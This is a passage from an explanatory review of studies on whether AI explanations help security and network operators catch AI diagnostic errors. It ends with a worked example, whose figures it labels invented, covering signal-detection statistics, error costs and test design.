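The comparison with RCACopilot was between two shadow operators, so their roles did not differ, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanations. BiAn named a device and explained its choice, and RCACopilot did neither. An operator told only that the cause was a hardware fault would still have to find the faulty router. A third shadow operator, who saw BiAn's ranking without its explanations, would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

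At meetings after each incident, the operators also rated BiAn's explanations from 0 (not helpful) to 2 (very helpful). In high-risk incidents they seldom gave a 0, even when BiAn ranked the wrong device first. Wang and colleagues say that these explanations often still contained useful context, and that operators usually check several of the top-ranked devices anyway. This is plausible, since an explanation that wrongly identifies B3 as the cause might also mention that B2 is unreachable. But a good rating therefore does not show that the diagnosis was correct, or that the explanation helped anyone notice an incorrect one.

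Another weakness of the ratings is that operators gave them after learning the answer. Someone who has just learned that B2 was at fault can easily pick out the useful clue in an explanation that would have misled them an hour earlier. The researchers asked for independent ratings and told operators that negative ones were just as valuable, which should have reduced any pressure to be polite.

The effect of BiAn's errors matters most in high-risk incidents, where it saved the most time. In a separate test on 357 past incidents, its top suspect was correct 95.5 per cent of the time overall, but less than 90 per cent in high-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues do not report the shadow operators' times separately for cases where BiAn was right and cases where it was wrong. If its correct answers saved ten minutes and its wrong ones added twenty, the average would still look excellent. The comparison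 also does not show how often a shadow operator first settled on the wrong device.

A recent study in a security operations centre leaves a similar question open. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent about 14 months at a university's centre, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI companion that investigates an alert, gathers the evidence and drafts a report. Other analysts could use it during the last four months, and in more than 90 per cent of cases they reused its output in the report that closed the alert. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

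Banstola and colleagues think that ease of checking was the main reason analysts used the companion. It laid out its evidence as an analyst would, and later versions added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This could support the idea that explanations work when they help people verify an answer, but reuse measures reliance, and evidence that looks easy to check may reassure analysts who never check it. Most alerts at the centre were harmless, so even a companion that called every alert harmless would usually have been right. To find out whether analysts were checking, the researchers would need to know how often analysts reused the companion's output when it was wrong.

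### Comparing explanations

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, tested the effect of explanations more directly. They recruited 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge for an AI-assisted task that involved blocking malicious internet domains. Each person worked in only one condition, which avoided carry-over effects.

The explanations did not improve performance. People who saw them reported lower trust in the AI, though they did not find the task more demanding. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and that seeing how the AI distinguished between domains may have made them less sure of it. For example, an analyst who is wary of newly registered domains might lose confidence in an AI that gives more weight to how many digits the name contains.

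This result, from people who knew the subject, is a counterexample to the assumption that explanations build trust. Lower trust is not necessarily a bad outcome, because the participants may have trusted the AI too much without explanations. If so, they should have caught more of its errors with explanations, but an overall performance score can hide that improvement.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Even if the researchers had divided their participants into just two equal groups, the difference between the groups would have had to be about half a standard deviation for them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is five times the average effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

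Another experiment found large differences between kinds of explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Each person saw four alerts on each of four displays. One showed the AI's confidence, one gave a short written rationale, and one described what would have changed the recommendation. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the AI's confidence and let people open a rationale.

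| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | "Trust calibration" (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| What would change it | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The column labelled "trust calibration" contains scores from a trust questionnaire, rescaled to 0–100. A higher score therefore means more trust, not better calibration, and the paper does not report how often the AI was right. Rajhans advises designers to aim for well-calibrated trust instead of as much trust as possible, but this measure does not distinguish between the two.

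The figures for changed judgements have a similar problem. Rajhans calls the hybrid's 23 per cent a rate of "justified" reversals, but the figure includes every change of mind after reading an explanation, even from a right answer to a wrong one. The paper also reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. That would be an important finding about over-reliance, but supporting it would require a count of how often novices accepted wrong recommendations with each display.

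The improvement in accuracy is more informative. The hybrid beat the display that showed only confidence by 17 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. That is about 16 more correct decisions out of 96, since 24 people each saw four alerts on each display, and Rajhans calls for larger studies before generalising. No condition showed the recommendation by itself, but the confidence display is a sensible baseline for the reason Bansal's experiment suggested. The size of the improvement over that baseline makes the hybrid worth testing again, with known errors and a count of how many of them people catch.

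Showing people less data may also help. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built a tool that learns from earlier investigations which kinds of data are relevant to an alert. They tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants saw all the data about each alert in one version of the task and only the data the tool selected in another. Both versions explained how each piece of data counted for or against each type of attack, but the AI did not recommend an answer.

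With the selected data, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Trust in the explanations was slightly lower, at 4.95 compared with 5.23, but the researchers report no significant difference.

With the selected data, participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of these came from a single kind of alert that tended to trigger a false alarm from the AI. No participant classified this kind correctly with all the data, but seven of the 13 did with the selection. This is encouraging because these are cases where a person has to recognise that the AI is wrong. The result supports selecting data carefully, not adding explanations, since participants had explanations either way. Their accuracy went back to 65.4 per cent when they could switch between the selected data and all of it, though tiredness may have played a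 part because that version always came last.

### When the agent is wrong

A Microsoft trial comes much closer to measuring whether people correct an automated system. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts suspected phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

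The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company. Each decided whether 25 real emails were malicious, with links to the evidence about each one. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email correctly identified earned four times as many points as a harmless one. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | Order of emails | Information from the agent |
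|---|---|---|
| Control (52 analysts) | Random | None |
| Blind (59) | Those the agent judged malicious came first | None, and no mention of AI |
| Aware (56) | Same as the blind group | Verdict, written explanation and how often each kind of verdict was right |

The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono had to create its errors. To make the agent appear to miss a malicious email, the researchers reversed its verdict and attached an explanation that fitted a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. They made sure nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email. Each analyst's queue contained one such error and one harmless email labelled malicious.

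The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdicts. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer without them.

| Agent's verdict | Control group agreed | Aware group agreed |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", and right | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", but wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", and right | 65% | 86% |
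| "Not malicious", but wrong | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails that it had labelled harmless, compared with 17 per cent in the control group. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Missing a malicious email is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one, because the malicious email stays in somebody's inbox.

The two small differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts uncritically. The evidence is consistent with that, but each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial could have missed a 20-percentage-point increase in over-reliance.

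For the "not malicious" verdicts, sensitivity (d′) works out at about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the aware group, while the threshold (c) rises from −0.28 to 0.49. The agent's output made analysts more reluctant to disagree with the agent, as the heat maps did with the radiologists, but no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

That reluctance was reasonable under the trial's scoring. The analysts knew that about 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right, and accepting all 20 would have earned 19 of the 23 available points. Given their rates of agreement, the aware group would score about 18.5 points and the control group only 15.7, because the control group raised so many false alarms. The aware group's behaviour would do more harm than the control group's only if a missed phishing email were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false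 alarm. In many organisations it would be, since one stolen administrator's password can give an attacker access to the whole network.

The order of the emails could also explain part of the increase in missed errors. Four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, and only one was among the remaining 20. Because of the prevalence effect, these analysts might have missed more malicious emails even without seeing a verdict. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so it would be the ideal comparison, but Bono reports behaviour on the agent's errors only for the aware and control groups.

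These rates imply that, over the whole queue, the aware group classified about 83 per cent of emails correctly and the control group about 68 per cent. The agent alone would have scored 92 per cent. Both groups caught about four of the five malicious emails. The aware group was more accurate because it raised about three false alarms per queue, compared with about seven in the control group.

The aware group spent more time than the control group on each malicious email (an average of 2.8 minutes versus 1.9) and less on each harmless one (1.8 versus 2.4). (The paper gives these figures in seconds, but only minutes match its totals for the queue.) Bono interprets this as analysts moving their attention to where it was most useful. The analysts may also have been slower on the malicious emails because these came first, when they were still getting used to the task. The aware group took 50.5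 minutes in total and the control group took 56.9, a difference well within chance.

The trial's headline results are much more favourable. Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and were up to 77 per cent more accurate. Both figures assume a different workflow in which the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the rest. The accuracy figure combines the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's classifications of the others, and assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original emails. With the error rates used in the trial, the gain in accuracy falls to 48 per cent.

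Comparison with the blind group suggests that between 78 and 87 per cent of the gain in speed came from sending analysts only the suspicious emails, and the other 13 to 22 per cent from letting them see the agent's output, depending on the assumptions. That output included the verdict, the explanation and the agent's stated accuracy. The verdict was on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate text file that analysts had to open, and Bono does not report how many did. A fourth group that saw verdicts without explanations would have shown whether the explanations made any difference.

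Bono treats the increase in missed errors as a further reason to let the agent close emails by itself, as the product already does, because analysts would mostly agree with it anyway. Yet the aware group caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had classified as harmless, which nobody would catch if the agent closed them. But reviewing the 20 emails took about 37 minutes, or more than an hour of work for each error caught, compared with about four minutes for each malicious email caught among those the agent had flagged. As a compromise, a centre that lets an agent close cases could review a random sample of them, which would at least show whether the agent's error rate was rising.

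### What the studies measured

Some measures in the table are partial. For instance, intending to follow advice shown on a slide is weaker evidence of reliance than making a decision that affects someone's pay.

| Study | Trust | Reliance | Correctness | Time | Isolated the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soroko and colleagues | Questionnaire | Intention to follow one recommendation | No | No | No; both versions gave the firewall's reasons |
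| Nakamura and Eguchi | No; helpfulness ratings only | No | Only as users judged it | No | No; no comparison group |
| Wang and colleagues | No; helpfulness ratings only | No | For the tool, not for operators using it | Time to root cause | No; compared with manual work and a coarser tool |
| Banstola and colleagues | Field observations | Reuse of the companion's output | Not in the headline results | Estimated savings | No; no comparison group |
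| Roch and colleagues | Self-reported | Not in the headline results | Task performance | Not in the headline results | Yes |
| Rajhans | Questionnaire, labelled "trust calibration" | Changes of mind, right or wrong | Yes | Yes | No; compared kinds of explanation |
| Singh and colleagues | Questionnaire about the explanations | No | Yes | Yes | No; every version had explanations |
| Bono | No | Agreement with right and wrong verdicts | Yes | Yes | No; verdicts and explanations came together |

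## A worked example: testing explanations in a network operations centre

No study in that table both isolated the effect of the explanation and reported how many wrong decisions people corrected. The test in this example does both, but its data and prices are invented.

A company's diagnosis system currently shows operators only a recommendation, such as "Isolate B3", and the company wants to know whether to add explanations. It recruits 60 administrators from several operations centres and randomly assigns 20 to each of three conditions. In condition A, operators see only the recommendation. In condition B, they also see a written rationale, such as "The link between B3 and A1 is flapping, and B3 has raised many alerts." In condition C, the rationale also links to live counters showing how many packets B3 and each of its neighbours are losing. Operators in all three conditions can open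 these counters from the dashboard, so the links only make them quicker to reach.

Each operator judges the same 20 replayed incidents. The system is right in 14 and wrong in 6. A replay cannot show whether a new repair would have worked, so every rejection of a wrong decision counts as a successful intervention, on the assumption that the operator would then make the right repair. After each choice, and before learning the outcome, operators rate their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

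### The results

| | A: recommendation alone | B: written rationale | C: rationale with linked counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected, of 120 | 66 (55%) | 48 (40%) | 84 (70%) |
| Right decisions rejected, of 280 | 42 (15%) | 14 (5%) | 28 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78.5% | 84% |
| Agreement with the system | 73% | 84.5% | 72% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
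| Mean trust | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Trust in right decisions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Trust in wrong decisions | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The summary figures for condition A can be calculated from its counts. Operators rejected 66 wrong decisions and accepted 238 right ones, so they were correct in 304 of 400 cases, or 76 per cent. They also accepted 54 wrong decisions, so they agreed with the system in 292 cases, or 73 per cent. Their rejection rates were 55 per cent for wrong decisions and 15 per cent for right ones, which convert to z values of 0.126 and −1.036. Sensitivity is the first z value minus the second, 1.16, and the threshold is minus half their sum, 0.46.

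Operators in condition B missed 72 failures, 18 more than in A, although trust, agreement, accuracy and sensitivity were all higher in B. Accuracy was higher because they also made 28 fewer needless interventions.

Sensitivity and missed failures could both rise because the threshold more than doubled. Operators with the rationale had to be much more suspicious before they would intervene. With A's threshold and their own sensitivity, they would have rejected about 60 per cent of wrong decisions and 12 per cent of right ones, which is better than A on both counts.

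The trust ratings support the same conclusion once they are split by whether the system was right. Compared with A, the written rationale raised trust in right decisions by 0.7 points and in wrong ones by 1.0, so operators' ratings distinguished less between the two. The linked counters left trust in right decisions unchanged and lowered trust in wrong ones by 0.7. C has the lowest average of the three only because its operators trusted the system's mistakes less, so a manager who chose by average trust would rank the conditions in exactly the wrong order.

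### Pricing the errors

Suppose that a missed failure adds 60 minutes of outage and a needless intervention adds 3. The totals are:

A: 54 × 60 + 42 × 3 = 3,366 minutes

B: 72 × 60 + 14 × 3 = 4,362 minutes

C: 36 × 60 + 28 × 3 = 2,244 minutes

Compared with A, the written rationale saves 84 minutes of needless interventions and adds 1,080 minutes of missed failures.

These figures assume that operators lose no time when they catch an error, which is optimistic. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a diagnosis system for the network of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its operators said that they lose 20 minutes to a confident but wrong diagnosis, because they have to disprove it before they can start the real work. Adding 20 minutes for every wrong decision that operators reject raises the totals to 4,686, 5,322 and 3,924 minutes but doesn't change their order.

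Given the minutes assigned to each type of error, operators in this test would have done best to reject every recommendation. That would have caused 280 needless interventions and no missed failures in each condition, for a loss of 840 minutes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the standard rule for security alerts: investigate if the probability of an attack exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a missed attack. The equivalent threshold here is 3 ÷ 63, or 4.8 per cent. Because 30 per cent of recommendations were wrong, an operator who knew nothing else about a recommendation should have rejected it.

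That advice depends heavily on the assumption that a rejection always leads to the right repair. The weakest part of this design is that it had no group working without recommendations. Such a group would have let the company estimate how often a rejection leads to the right repair.

### The error rate at work

A real system would probably be wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, and the verdict on the written rationale depends on how much less. If p is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, the expected cost per decision in minutes is:

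A: 60 × 0.45 × p + 3 × 0.15 × (1 − p)

B: 60 × 0.60 × p + 3 × 0.05 × (1 − p)

B results in fewer minutes of outage than A when 9p is smaller than 0.3(1 − p), or when p is below 1 in 31 (about 3.2 per cent). The next table gives the minutes of outage per 1,000 decisions, assuming that operators' rejection rates are the same as in the test.

| Share of decisions wrong | A | B | C | Accept everything | Reject everything |
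|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8,415 | 10,905 | 5,610 | 18,000 | 2,100 |
| 10% | 3,105 | 3,735 | 2,070 | 6,000 | 2,700 |
| 4% | 1,512 | 1,584 | 1,008 | 2,400 | 2,880 |
| 1% | 716 | 509 | 477 | 600 | 2,970 |

C costs less than A at any error rate, because its operators made fewer errors of both kinds. B costs less than C only when fewer than about 0.8 per cent of decisions are wrong. When 10 per cent are wrong, C is the only condition that does better than rejecting everything.

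The break-even point depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In their simulation, Chowdhury and Tanvir count a missed attack as ten times worse. At that ratio, the written rationale would beat the bare recommendation whenever fewer than 6.3 per cent of decisions were wrong. At the four-to-one ratio that Bono used to pay security analysts, the threshold would be 14 per cent.

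Published error rates fall on both sides of the 3.2 per cent break-even point. Chraim, Janzing and Evans (2026), in *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks*, tested a diagnosis system at Amazon Web Services on 35 incidents that its rule-based automation had failed to resolve. The system's first choice was the exact root cause in 26 incidents and wrong in the other nine, an error rate of 26 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 42 per cent. AI agents' error rates also seem to be well above the break-even point. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026), the best agent scored 0.757 at locating faults, on a measure where 1 means it found every faulty device and flagged no healthy ones.

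Gaikwad and Pandey report that CoreSec blames the wrong component in under 1 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for the scoring system it replaced. It achieves this partly by giving no diagnosis when the evidence is missing or contradictory. On the invented figures, a centre should avoid the written rationale if it uses the older system, but prefer it to no explanation if it uses CoreSec. CoreSec's true error rate may be somewhat higher than reported, because the engineers who decided what had caused each incident could see its answer.

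The company needs the error rate for the recommendations that its operators review. A tool's overall accuracy can be misleading if operators never see the easy incidents, because tools such as Alibaba's BiAn are less accurate on high-risk incidents.

### Why the rejection rates may change

The table of costs assumes that an operator who catches 55 per cent of errors when they are common will catch the same share when they are rare. The prevalence effect makes this unlikely. The students whose results Epping and colleagues reanalysed showed the effect even though they knew before each block how common the targets would be, so telling operators the true error rate may not prevent it.

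If rarer errors raised every threshold by 0.5 without changing sensitivity, operators would catch 35 per cent of wrong decisions in A, 23 per cent in B and 51 per cent in C. The order would not change, but the break-even point between A and B would fall from 3.2 to about 1.8 per cent. The written rationale would then be worthwhile only with an even more accurate system.

Explanations might also work differently when errors are rarer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was correct 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them, which made it easier to check the calculations against the map. People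 using the less reliable aid were more likely to reject good advice, but the extra detail removed this difference. People using the more reliable aid were more likely to accept bad advice, and the extra detail did not reduce this difference, possibly because they had largely stopped checking.

The linked counters could lose their advantage if operators stop opening the links, as they may after following 50 correct recommendations in a row. They would then be using C much as others use B. Logging how often operators open the links would give an early warning.

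### How certain the differences are

The 120 judgements of wrong decisions in each condition came from only 20 people, so they contain less information than judgements from 120 different people would. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if each person always answers alike. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

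design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

If the correlation is 0.2, the design effect for the six wrong decisions is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 120 judgements carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. For the 14 right decisions, the design effect is 3.6, so the 280 judgements carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. The table shows the differences between conditions in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that allow for this correlation.

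| Comparison | Wrong decisions rejected | Right decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| B compared with A | −15 (−33 to +3) | −10 (−19 to −1) |
| C compared with B | +30 (+13 to +47) | +5 (−3 to +13) |
| C compared with A | +15 (−2 to +32) | −5 (−15 to +5) |

An analyst who ignored clustering would calculate an interval of −28 to −2 points for the change in errors caught from A to B, and report that the written rationale significantly increased missed failures. The interval corrected for clustering includes zero. The result would be significant only if the intraclass correlation were below about 0.09. The 0.2 used here is an assumption, which the company should replace with an estimate from its own data.

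The best single estimate is still a fall of 15 points, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 33. The break-even error rate is just as uncertain. If the true fall were 33 points, the written rationale would be worthwhile only when fewer than 1.5 per cent of decisions were wrong, and if there were no fall, it would be worthwhile at any error rate.

The rise in the threshold c from A to B is between 2 and 2.6 times its standard error, depending on how closely an operator's two rejection rates are related, while the rise in d′ is no more than about one standard error. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the written rationale made operators more reluctant to intervene, but it has little evidence that they became better judges. It can also be confident that operators caught more errors with linked counters than with the rationale alone, even after allowing for the three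 comparisons. It is still unclear whether linked counters are better than no explanation.

### How many operators and incidents

With 20 operators per condition, the test had about a 38 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 55 to 40 per cent. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the company would need about 170 independent judgements of wrong decisions in each condition. The design effect doubles this to 340, or 57 operators judging six wrong decisions each. Comparing C with A would take about 54 operators per condition.

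Giving each operator more incidents has a limited benefit. If everyone judged 12 wrong decisions instead of six, the company would still need 46 operators per condition, and no number of incidents would bring that number below about 34. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* also concludes that recruiting more people adds the most statistical power in psychology experiments in general.

These calculations assume that the six wrong decisions represent every mistake the system might make. Suppose that 15 of the 18 extra missed failures in B came from two incidents in which the rationale truthfully described a symptom of the wrong router. Testing hundreds more operators could confirm that the rationale misleads people about those two incidents, but it wouldn't show whether it does so in general.

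*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that an analysis has to allow for variation between the items people judge, as well as between people, if its conclusions are to apply to new items. Otherwise it will produce too many false positives. In this test, the analysis has to allow for the possibility that an explanation helps more with some incidents than with others. Differences in difficulty between incidents do not matter, because every incident appears in all three conditions.

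A small set of incidents also limits the test's ability to detect an effect, however many operators take part. If the effect of the rationale varied between incidents with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with six wrong decisions and unlimited operators would have about a one in three chance of detecting an average effect of 15 points. With 20 wrong decisions, the chance would be nearly nine in ten.

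The company can get those 20 without lengthening anyone's session by preparing a right and a wrong recommendation for every incident and varying which six incidents get the wrong one for each operator. For each incident, six of the 20 operators in every condition would then see the wrong recommendation.

In a crossover design, each operator works in more than one condition, so differences in operators' general readiness to reject no longer add noise to the comparison. If that readiness accounted for all the correlation within operators, 23 people working in both A and B could detect the 15-point fall, compared with 114 in two separate groups. If half of the correlation came from differences in how people respond to the rationale, about 40 people would be needed. Each person would have to judge 40 incidents, 20 in each condition.

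Carry-over makes a crossover less suitable for comparing A with C. An operator who learns from the links to check neighbouring routers may keep checking them from the dashboard after the links disappear, which would make the bare recommendation look better than it is.

### Fitting a single model

Calculating d′ separately for each operator and then averaging would not work well here. At a 5 per cent rejection rate, about half of B's operators would reject none of the 14 right decisions, so their scores would need the kind of correction described earlier. Simulations in *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* show that such corrections distort the estimates and produce too many false differences between conditions.

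A mixed-effects model avoids this by analysing all 1,200 decisions together. It combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of the rationale, with random effects, which describe how much operators and incidents vary around that average. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how to build signal detection into such a model. Adapted to this test, its basic form is:

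z(probability of rejecting) = −c + d′ × W + operator's deviation + incident's deviation

W is +½ when the recommendation is wrong and −½ when it is right. Putting A's values into the first two terms gives 0.126 for wrong recommendations and −1.036 for right ones, the z values calculated earlier. In the full model, c and d′ can differ between conditions, each operator has their own threshold and sensitivity, and the effect of an explanation can vary between incidents. If an operator has few informative answers, the model estimates their threshold and sensitivity partly from everyone else's answers, so nobody needs a special adjustment.

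The model's estimates may well be more uncertain than those from a simpler analysis. In Zloteanu and Vuorre's example, based on a real experiment, 106 people each judged whether 40 videos showed someone lying. Even with 4,240 judgements, the interval for average sensitivity ran from −0.35 to 0.38, because both the judges and the people in the videos varied so much.

Complex models can also fail on small samples. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites a simulation in which even a simple model of yes-or-no answers needed at least 50 groups of 50 observations to give reliable estimates. This test has 60 operators with 20 decisions each. The company should therefore register a fairly simple model in advance. It should then check the model's results by calculating the share of errors each operator caught and comparing the averages across conditions.

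Before running a larger test, the centre can use the results of this one to simulate the new design thousands of times, with realistic variation between operators and between incidents. It can then count how often the planned analysis detects the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses this method to plan studies in which people rate computer-written text. Simulation is more dependable than the design-effect formula, which leaves out variation between incidents.

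### The verdict

The manager who has to decide does not need most of these statistics. A suitable report would read:

> We recommend against switching on the written rationale by itself. Operators who saw it trusted the system more, but they missed 72 of its 120 wrong recommendations, compared with 54 when they saw no explanation. Chance could account for that increase, but there is no sign that the rationale helps them catch errors. We suggest trying the version with linked counters on a randomly chosen half of shifts. Operators who had it missed only 36 wrong recommendations, which is clearly better than the rationale alone and probably better than no explanation, though the test was too small to be sure. This advice assumes that a missed failure costs about 20 times as much as a needless intervention, and that more than 3 per cent of the recommendations operators review are wrong. We ask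 that engineers check a random sample of last quarter's recommendations before the trial starts. If fewer than 1 per cent were wrong, the written rationale may be as good as the linked version. We expect operators to miss a larger share of errors at work, where errors are rarer than in the test. We also assumed that everyone who rejected a wrong recommendation would then fix the fault, which will not always be true. During the trial, we will record repairs and how often operators open the links. We need a second test to settle whether linked counters are better than no explanation. It should have about 54 operators in each group, a wider range of system errors, a group working without recommendations, and real repairs on an emulated network. We advise against setting a target for average trust, because trust was lowest in the group that caught the most errors.
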